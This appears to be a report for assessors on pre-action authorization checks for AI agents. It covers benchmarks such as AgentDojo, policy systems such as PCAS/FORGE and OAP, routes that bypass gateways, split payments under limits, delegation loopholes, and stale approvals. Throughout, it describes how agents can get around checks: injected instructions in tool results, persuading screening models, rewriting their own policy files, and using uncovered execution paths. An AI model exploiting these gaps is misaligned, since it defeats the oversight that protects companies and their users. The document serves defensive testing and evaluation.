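In the researchers' test, Aegis blocked all 48 attacks and stopped six of 500 harmless calls, a false-alarm rate of 1.2%. The attacks used techniques that security researchers had already documented, and Aegis's patterns target techniques of the same kind. The perfect score therefore shows that Aegis recognises the attacks its developers expected. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that it may miss new variants.

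The 1.2% figure may not apply to other agents either. All six false alarms were database queries that used the word OR to combine conditions, as in a search for customers in Leeds or York. They were flagged because attackers often use OR to get around a filter. The rate could be much higher for an agent that often writes such queries, and might be zero for one that never uses a database, so a company should measure it on its own agent's calls.

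Whether an action fits a pattern of attack also has little bearing on whether it is authorised. An email that sends a confidential file to a journalist may contain nothing suspicious, since the harm depends on the recipient. The law firm could write its recipient rule in the third stage, but it would have to supply the list of grants.

### PCAS and the history behind an action

Some rules depend on what happened before the call. A firm might forbid its agent to email anything based on the merger memo. If the agent reads the memo, writes a summary and emails the summary, neither the recipient nor the file name shows that the summary is based on the memo.

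PCAS, short for Policy Compiler for Agentic Systems, can enforce rules like this. Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026), in *Policy Compiler for Secure Agentic Systems*, represent an agent's work as a graph G, in which each event has links from the earlier events it depends on. For a proposed action *a*, the system finds slice(a, G), which contains everything that the action depends on directly or indirectly. It allows the action only if

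P(a, slice(a, G)) = ALLOW,

where P is the policy. In the example, the slice for the email would include the summary and the memo, so the policy could refuse it. An action needs a rule that permits it, and a rule that forbids it takes precedence. When PCAS refuses an action, it explains why and can suggest what to do, such as asking a supervisor for approval first.

In the paper's best-known result, PCAS raised compliance from 48% to 93% on tasks from τ²-bench, a set of simulated customer service conversations in which an agent has to follow a company's rules. Without PCAS, the agents had the rules only in their instructions. This is a fairer test of an authorisation check than the Vault contest, because the company's rules were the same with and without PCAS.

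However, the 93% figure is the share of runs in which the agent completed the task correctly. No run with PCAS broke the enforced policy, so the remaining 7% must have failed for other reasons. A check can stop a forbidden refund, but the agent still has to work out what to do instead. The result also comes from only six selected tasks, with 90 runs in each group.

A later version of the paper, which renames the system FORGE, reports much smaller gains on a wider set of tasks. Average success rose from 74.7% to 81.5% on airline tasks and from 86.3% to 87.4% on retail tasks. The improvement came mostly from tasks in which the check had refused something, where success rose by 31 percentage points on airline tasks and eight on retail tasks. This is expected, since the check should affect the outcome only when it refuses something. The gain therefore depends on how often the agent would otherwise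 break the rules, which newer models may do less often.

The later version also shows how much depends on the policy. Palumbo and colleagues ran the same system with two policies on AgentDojo, a benchmark that hides hostile instructions in tool results to divert an agent from its task. The stricter policy refuses any consequential action once the agent has read untrusted text. The other checks where each argument came from, and may allow a payment if, for example, the user specified the recipient. They compared both with a simpler defence, in which a model reads the user's request and selects the tools the agent may use. All four setups also repeated the user's request to the agent after each batch of tool results.

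| Additional defence | Ordinary tasks completed | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| None | 83.7% | 14.1% |
| Tools selected by a model | 73.4% | 3.1% |
| FORGE, policy on argument sources | 62.5% | 0.9% |
| FORGE, policy on untrusted text | 33.2% | 0.6% |

The strictest policy completed about half as many tasks as the policy on argument sources and reduced successful attacks by only 0.3 percentage points. Few companies would accept that trade-off. The choice between FORGE with the policy on argument sources and the simpler tool filter is harder. Cutting successful attacks from 3.1% to 0.9% may well justify losing another 11 percentage points of useful work for an agent that makes large payments, but probably not for one that books meeting rooms.

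These success rates include some attacks that the check stopped, because AgentDojo gives the attacker credit for certain attempted calls. Without those attacks, the rates for the two FORGE policies fall to 0.2% and 0.3%. The remaining attacks involve the agent's final reply to the user, which did not go through the check.

### The cost of checking every call

OAP took a median of 53 milliseconds to reach a decision on APort's server, excluding network travel time. Running the check locally took longer, at 174 milliseconds, because it required starting a separate Python process. Aegis added a median of 8.3 milliseconds on a local machine, including the exchange between the agent and the check. FORGE took 0.72 milliseconds with 32 agents running at once. Microsoft's *Securing MCP* reports less than a millisecond for its own tool-call checks, but counts only policy evaluation time.

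The timings cover different parts of the process in each system, so they do not show which system is fastest. They suggest, however, that delay is rarely a good reason to skip the check. At 53 milliseconds each, checks on 200 calls would add less than 11 seconds to a task that might take an hour.

Refusals can add more time than the checks themselves. Palumbo and colleagues tested their system on a group of agents that look for links between drugs and health problems. The agents were supposed to get a supervisor's approval before consulting a government database of drug labels. Across 15 runs without enforcement, they consulted it 40 times without approval. With enforcement, they never consulted it without approval, and all 15 answers were still correct. The average run took 67.3 seconds instead of 59.4, mainly because agents tried to use the database, were refused, asked for approval and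 tried again.

### Fixed rules and model-based screening

OAP, Aegis and PCAS rely mainly on fixed rules, so the same call under the same conditions always gets the same decision. Claude Code's auto mode instead has a language model read each proposed call and judge whether it is acceptable.

A model's main advantage is that it can respond to situations nobody wrote a rule for. Rules about vendors and amounts would let OpenAI's invoice agent renew the software subscription, but a model given a description of the agent's task might detect that renewal meant signing a contract.

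But an attacker can try to persuade a screening model, just as the Vault contestants persuaded the banking agent. Palumbo and colleagues cite an evaluation of 12 published defences against hostile instructions, in which attackers who adapted their methods to each defence got past all 12, with success rates above 90%. A rule that sets a numeric limit of 100 will reject 500 whatever the attacker writes.

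Fixed rules also give an assessor better evidence than a model's decisions do. If the decision log contains the call, the policy version and any other information the decision used, the assessor can run the rule again and should get the same answer. Fatmi's system keeps these details for that purpose. A model may answer differently the second time. Even if its settings remove the randomness, a small change in wording can alter its decision. An assessor would have to estimate the model's error rate from many test cases, and do so again whenever the company changes the model.

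Fixed rules can be wrong. Palumbo and colleagues wrote theirs with help from Claude Code and then reviewed them by hand. If a rule mistranslates the company's written policy, PCAS will enforce it as reliably as a correct one. Rules also depend on accurate facts, such as which recipients belong to the firm.

Some systems combine rules with a model. *AgentTrust* (2026) first applies 170 rules, then uses a model to assess calls that the rules leave ambiguous. This keeps most decisions fast and repeatable, though the ambiguous ones still depend on the model.

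*Parallax* (2026) shows that pushing such a combination towards perfect security can block many legitimate calls. Its researchers sent 280 harmful tool calls directly to the check, as if an attacker already controlled the agent. With the default settings, the check blocked 277 of them and none of 50 legitimate calls. The strictest settings blocked all 280 harmful calls, but also 36% of the legitimate ones. The three harmful calls that got through under the default settings were all ambiguous, and the screening model had classified them as harmless. One was a command that lists a program's environment settings. The model correctly classified it as read-only, but such settings often contain passwords.

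Suppose an agent makes 100,000 calls and 100 of them are attacks. At these rates, the default settings would miss about one attack. The strictest settings would catch it, but would also refuse about 36,000 legitimate calls. The test included only 50 legitimate calls, so both false-alarm rates are rough, and the rate for the default settings could be as high as about 6%. Even so, few people would keep using an agent if a third of its legitimate calls were refused, and those who did might start approving everything the check stopped.

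It is probably best to use fixed rules for anything a company can express as a number, a name or a list, such as payment limits and approved recipients. A model can then check the calls that the rules allow, and refuse any that look problematic or refer them to a person. The model should not be able to permit a call that a rule has refused, because an attacker who persuaded the model could then get around the rule. The decision log should record whether a rule or the model made each decision, so that an assessor can rerun the rules and test the model on a sample.

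## How to assess a system that checks actions in advance

Knowing that a check runs before each action tells an assessor little about what the agent can do. In Uchibeke's banking contest, the same software allowed almost every transfer under one policy and none under another. The assessor therefore needs to examine the policy and whether the system enforces it on every action that matters.

### The policy and who can change it

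A system that checks actions in advance also enforces mistaken rules, so the assessor should start with the company's written policy, find the rule that implements each requirement, and submit requests at each limit and just past it. For a 100-dollar limit, the assessor would request payments of 100 dollars and 100.01 dollars, and one of 100 pounds if the agent can pay in other currencies.

A correct rule can also lose its restrictions on the way to the system that applies it. Zhou and Zhang imagine a user who lets an agent send one summary to Alice. The policy records both the summary and the recipient, but the system then issues a credential that only says "may send mail". The mail service sees nothing except the credential, so it accepts an email to Bob. Every component has worked as designed. Zhou and Zhang write the condition that failed as

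α(E(M(P))) ⊆ ⟦P⟧,

where P is the approved policy, M(P) the credentials and rules that implement it, E the effects these allow, α a translation of those effects into the policy's terms, and ⟦P⟧ the effects that the policy permits. Software can verify this only if the policy and the tools' effects have precise descriptions and no action can bypass the controls. An assessor can more easily look for a counterexample, such as an email to a test address that plays the part of Bob.

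The assessor also needs the policy's history, because each decision has to be judged by the rules in force when it was made. Policy changes can be small and easy to overlook. *Agenra* (2026), which describes a language for agent permissions, mentions an app builder that doubled its agent's free-message quota in a single code change. Agenra's software checks whether a revised policy keeps existing workflows running. In a test on 51 revisions written by the researchers, it certified all 21 that preserved the workflows and none of the 30 that did not. But a revision can preserve every workflow and still be unsafe. Raising one agent's quota for sending a report broke no workflows but allowed a second approved send. Reviewers should therefore check what new actions a policy change allows, as well as which workflows it breaks.

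An agent that can edit its own policy can remove its own limits. *aiAuthZ* (2026) describes a gateway that keeps the policy and signing keys off the agent's machine and gives the agent no credentials to read or change them. An assessor can test this by trying to change a rule with the agent's credentials. An agent may also have indirect access to its policy. If a company keeps its policy files in a code repository, a coding agent with permission to merge changes there may be able to rewrite its own rules. The assessor should also list the people who can change the policy and find out whether an agent's developer can approve a change alone.

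### Routes around the check

*guardscope* (Toyoda, Leung and Bhuvaneswari, 2026) lists 15 paths by which an agent's decision can take effect. Besides calling a tool server over the network, the agent may start a program, open a network connection directly or schedule a job to run after its session ends. The paper then shows which paths a check can cover from each of several positions.

An ordinary gateway in front of the tool servers is certain to cover only one of the 15 paths, and permission checks built into the harness cover five. Coverage of some other paths depends on the setup. Five paths, including scheduled jobs and background processes, bypass every check outside the kernel, the core of the operating system, so adding a gateway to the harness's checks does not cover them. A check inside the kernel could cover at least 13 paths, but the file names and network addresses available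 to it do not show which tool or task they belong to.

To test part of this analysis, Toyoda and colleagues had a harness carry out 15 fixed actions on four of the paths while a separate kernel sensor recorded what happened. With a Microsoft gateway and the harness's permission checks both on, the controls examined all seven tool calls and none of the other eight actions. ActPlane, a control that runs in the kernel, examined seven of those eight. It missed the remaining one, a network message, and all seven tool calls because it did not monitor the operations involved. A control's position therefore sets only an upper limit on its coverage, so the assessor has to test the product the company uses.

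For each serious effect, such as an external email or a payment, the company should list every path by which the agent could cause it. The company may miscount these paths. *Governed MCP* (2026) withdrew an earlier claim that its system covered all 123 paths after a recount found 59, of which 43 had a check.

The assessor can look for routes that the check doesn't cover by comparing the decision log with a record of effects kept by a separate system. At the law firm, the assessor would look for the decision that allowed each delivery in the mail gateway's log. If a delivery has no matching decision, either the decision log lost an entry or the agent found a way round the check. In *ZeroGate*, a study of single-use approvals, Wang (2026) recommends that companies halt a rollout over any unexplained bypass until they have investigated it.

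### Permitted payments with a forbidden total

Fifty payments of 99 dollars all pass a 100-dollar limit but together move 4,950 dollars. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) calls this a cumulative violation, one that a check can recognise only by relating a call to earlier events. A local violation, such as a payment to a banned recipient, is evident from the call itself.

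Uchibeke acknowledges that the Open Agent Passport (OAP) has this weakness, because it judges each call separately. A draft of the next version adds running totals. For now, an agent's settings may suggest more protection than the system provides. The specification's sample passport lists a daily cap of 25,000 dollars, but the rules cannot look up outside information, so they can apply the cap only if the request includes the amount the agent has already spent that day.

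A running total can still fail when several agents act at once. *Stateful Governance for Concurrent Agentic Systems* (Peng and Wu, 2026) describes a team that has spent nine credits of a daily limit of ten. Two agents each ask to spend one more. Both checks read a total of nine and allow the payment, so the team ends up spending eleven. In a larger test, 256 transfers competed for a budget with room for 50. Two setups that read the total first and paid afterwards let about 80 through. Systems that protected the total until the payment was complete let through exactly 50.

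The simplest way to protect a shared budget is to process one payment at a time, but this makes unrelated teams wait for each other. Peng and Wu's system, MasuGate, makes agents wait only if they draw on the same budget. When each transfer took an extra 10 milliseconds, MasuGate processed 1.64 times as many transfers per second as the one-at-a-time method. With no extra delay, it was about 13% slower. Speed is therefore a weak reason to leave a shared budget unprotected.

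Suppose an agent has a limit of 100 dollars per payment and 1,000 dollars per day. Using a test account, the assessor can submit payments of 99 dollars one after another. The first ten come to 990 dollars, so the system should refuse the eleventh. The assessor should then reset the total and submit 50 of these payments at the same moment. The test should be repeated with two agents and with two payment tools that draw on the same account.

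Assessors may also want to try payments just before and after the daily total resets. The aiAuthZ gateway, for example, counts the allowed calls to each tool within fixed periods. With a counter like this, an agent can use its whole allowance at the end of one period and again at the start of the next. It can also avoid the limit by switching tools, because each tool has a separate counter. The gateway sensibly does not count refused calls, since an attacker could otherwise use up the allowance with requests that never ran.

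### Authority passed to other agents

When an agent delegates a task, the agents together can exceed the user's limit even if each obeys its own. In an example from Zhou and Zhang, a user authorises an agent to buy one item. The agent delegates the purchase to two others and lets each buy one, so the user may end up with two. To prevent this, the agents need a shared record in which one of them reserves the item before buying it. If the purchase request then times out, the item should stay reserved until someone confirms whether the order went through. An assessor can test this by starting both purchasing agents at once, and by cutting the connection just after one of them places an order.

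An agent can also gain access through delegation. OAP has no delegation rules yet, and it checks only the passport of the agent making the call. If the document agent has no right to make payments but can ask a payments agent to make one, the payment will pass the check as long as it is within the payments agent's limits. In Cloudflare's proposed access model, Silverlock instead sets a single limit on access for all agents working on a task. The assessor should have one agent ask another to do something forbidden, then confirm that the system refuses and that the log records the person who started the task.

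Withdrawing a grant should also stop the agents that depend on it, with some legitimate exceptions. In Zhou and Zhang's VERA system, a shared agent keeps its access while at least one other valid authorisation supports it. An assessor who finds an agent still working after a withdrawal should look for another authorisation before reporting a fault.

Agents can also pass information to each other without formal delegation, by writing to a shared file. *A Unified Policy Architecture (UPA)* (2026) gives a sample rule for this. Further writes to a data store need a security officer's approval if more than five users or programs have written to it within 24 hours, others are reading what they write, and nobody has declared the store a place for collaboration. A busy but harmless cache might also trigger the rule, so a company would have to adjust the numbers.

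An agent that serves a whole team raises a harder problem. In Silverlock's example, Alice may see revenue figures and Bob may not. If the agent answers Alice's question and later reuses the answer for Bob, it leaks the figures, even though it had permission to read them. According to Silverlock, no widely deployed system is known to fully prevent this. An assessor can at least test for the leak by placing an invented figure where only Alice can see it, having her ask the agent about it, and then having Bob ask the same question.

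### Approvals that go out of date

An approval can become invalid before the agent acts on it. *Runtime Control for AI Agents*, published in October 2026, illustrates this with an insurance claim. An agent is allowed to approve claims below 5,000 dollars without senior review, and it approves one for 4,800 dollars. Before the payment goes out, a revised estimate raises the loss to 7,200 dollars. A payment system that checks only whether an approval exists will still pay the claim.

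The proposed controller stores every fact and rule that an approval relied on. When one of them changes, it marks the approval as out of date and decides again. It also checks the approval immediately before the action, and no new information may enter the log between the two. Even if the estimate later returns to 4,800 dollars, the old approval stays invalid because the case changed in the meantime.

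The researchers replayed 42 invented cases, 27 with a fault and 15 without, and compared this controller with a system that never rechecks an approval.

| | Approval checked once | Approval rechecked |
|---|---|---|
| Outdated approvals found, out of 15 | 0 | 15 |
| Actions that should have been stopped but took effect, out of 23 | 15 | 1 |
| Proposed actions sent to a person, out of 43 | 5 | 14 |
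| Faultless cases held up unnecessarily, out of 15 | 0 | 1 |

The controller stopped 14 of the 15 affected actions. In the remaining case, the facts changed while the action was in progress, and the system had to compensate for the result afterwards.

These numbers show that the design works as intended on cases its developers wrote, but not that it beats a reasonable alternative, since the comparison system could not recheck anything. A simple rule that compared the amount with 5,000 dollars again at the time of payment would have caught the insurance claim. The rise in the share of actions sent to a person, from 12% to 33%, may be more informative, because people who receive more requests may read them less carefully.

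How well such a system works depends largely on which changes it treats as relevant. In five additional cases with only irrelevant changes, a version that reacted to every change made 74 unnecessary new decisions, while the version with a list of relevant facts made none. But if the list omits a fact that matters, an outdated approval can stay in force when that fact changes. An assessor should read the list, then approve a test action, change a fact that ought to matter and see whether the action still goes ahead.

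Rechecking can also waste a person's decision. A manager might approve a purchase that fits the budget, but another agent might spend the money first. In Peng and Wu's tests with competing transfers, systems that only rechecked lost every pending approval this way, while those that reserved the money during the wait lost none. However, while money is reserved, other work that needs the same budget has to wait or be refused.

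### Rules that need judgement

Some rules cannot be settled before an action, however good the check is. In *From Governance Norms to Enforceable Controls*, Koch (April 2026) proposes that a rule suits an advance check if the necessary facts are available beforehand, the rule is precise, it requires little human judgement, and a mistake would be hard to undo. Koch applies these criteria to an agent that compares quotes and drafts purchase orders.

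| Rule for the purchasing agent | Suited to an advance check? | How to apply it |
|---|---|---|
| Only approved vendors receive orders | Yes | Compare the vendor with a list before each order |
| Purchases above 5,000 euros need a person's approval | Yes | Hold the order until someone approves it |
| The agent uses only the systems it needs for purchasing | Mostly | Limit its credentials, then check individual actions |
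| Supplier rankings are fair, explainable and open to challenge | No | Design the ranking carefully, audit it periodically and send exceptions to a person |
| Every change can be traced and replayed | Partly | Record each action as it happens and test the replay later |

A company might replace the fairness rule with something a program can count, such as three quotes for every order. The log could then show perfect compliance even if the agent always ranked the same supplier first. A reviewer would notice this only by comparing many rankings. Koch therefore wants evaluators to check whether a control preserves the meaning of the original rule or has narrowed it into a misleading shortcut.

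The assessor should go through the company's whole policy this way. Each rule without an advance check needs a person responsible for it and a date for its next review.

### What the decision log proves

A grant log records the permissions an agent received, whereas a decision log records how the system applied them to individual actions. For the law firm's email tx-19, the grant log shows that Alvarez approved the recipient and the attachment. If the mail gateway checked emails in advance, its decision log would also show that it compared this email with the grant before delivery. The decision log would include emails the gateway refused, too.

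An entry marked "allowed" does not prove that the agent carried out the action. The program may have crashed, the mail server may have rejected the message, or the software may have sent something other than what was checked. *AIREP* (Abak, 2026) proposes a format that keeps four kinds of record separate. For an email from the document agent, these records would be as follows.

| Record | What it contains | What it leaves open |
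|---|---|---|
| Decision | The policy's answer, such as "release" | Whether any instruction went out |
| Control | A report that the instruction was sent or received | Whether the mail program acted on it |
| Execution | The mail program's report that it sent the email, failed or held it back | Whether the email arrived |
| Effect | An observation of the result, such as a delivery in the gateway's log | Whether sending the email was right |

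The control record includes a hash of the action that the check authorised, and the execution record includes a hash of the action that the program carried out. The hashes differ if someone changed the recipient between the check and the execution. Matching hashes show only that the two records agree. The effect record includes whether the observer was independent of the program that acted, because a mail program's report of its own success adds little evidence.

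Abak also treats a missing record differently from a reported failure. Without an execution record, an assessor cannot conclude that nothing happened. According to Wang, a crash may use up a permission before the action takes place, or a lost reply may hide an action that succeeded. In a test of 4,800 file uploads, Wang retrieved the files from the storage service and compared their contents with what the system had approved. Toyoda and colleagues similarly accepted a refusal only after confirming that the kernel sensor had recorded no trace of the action.

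AIREP is still experimental. Its basic format includes the name of the policy behind a decision but does not require the exact version, so an assessor may be unable to rerun the decision unless the company also stores that version.

### Testing whether the system refuses

An assessor can test the check directly with requests that are forbidden but harmless. At the law firm, one such request could be to send a blank document to a test address that the firm controls outside its own domain.

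1. Create a grant for the blank document and send it. The email should arrive. If it does not, later refusals may only mean that the mail system is broken.
2. Send a second blank document that no grant covers. Nothing should arrive, and the log should contain a refusal with the correct reason and policy version.
3. Try to send the second document by every other route on the company's list, including a direct connection to the mail server with the agent's own credentials.
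4. Make the policy service unavailable and send both documents again. A system that fails closed will refuse both, even the one with a valid grant. The component that blocks the emails should record the refusals itself, because the policy service's log may be unavailable too.
5. Restart the service. Any email still waiting should go through a new check before it leaves.

Toyoda and colleagues run a test like the second one before they measure anything. They wait until the control has blocked a forbidden action and logged the refusal, because a service that has started may not yet be enforcing its policy.

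The assessor should always check what happened to the action as well as what the log recorded. Companies often run a new check in shadow mode first, where it records what it would have decided without blocking anything. A log from this period can be full of refusals even though every action went ahead. Wang also warns about software that quietly skips the check when a request fails and is retried. A company may need a way round the check in an emergency, but using it should require separate authority and leave its own record.

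Stopping the policy service is safer in a test environment, but the third test proves little unless that environment has the same credentials and network rules as the live one. The company should repeat all five tests after any change to the harness, the tools or the policy, and can automate most of the work.

### Using the logs to revise permissions

Silverlock calls for periodic reviews of grants to use evidence from past runs, which decision logs can supply. Each kind of task has one template that lists its permissions, so a company needs to review only that template, however often the task runs.

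A permission that no run has used may still be necessary, for example to recover from a rare failure. If an agent has not used a permission in 300 comparable runs, a reviewer can be 95% confident that fewer than about 1% of such runs need it. But for a nightly job, 300 runs cover only ten months, which may not include the end of the financial year. The reviewer should ask the task's owner about rare events before removing the permission.

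Refusals are harder to interpret. Silverlock gives the example of an agent that reconciles a company's accounts every night. Once the agent has read the payment processor's report, the system blocks its access to the processor's support desk. An attacker has hidden an instruction in the accounts to attach the full account history to a support case, and the system refuses when the agent tries. If the same text appeared every night, the log would show the agent repeatedly requesting access to the support desk and being refused. A reviewer who granted that access would allow the attack to succeed. Silverlock therefore requires that the task's definition and the data's owner both support the request, in addition to evidence of failed work.

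The log may also be incomplete, because an agent may be using a permission through a route that the check does not cover. The permission will then wrongly appear unneeded. Before removing a permission that appears unused, the reviewer should compare the log with the records of the service that the permission gives access to.
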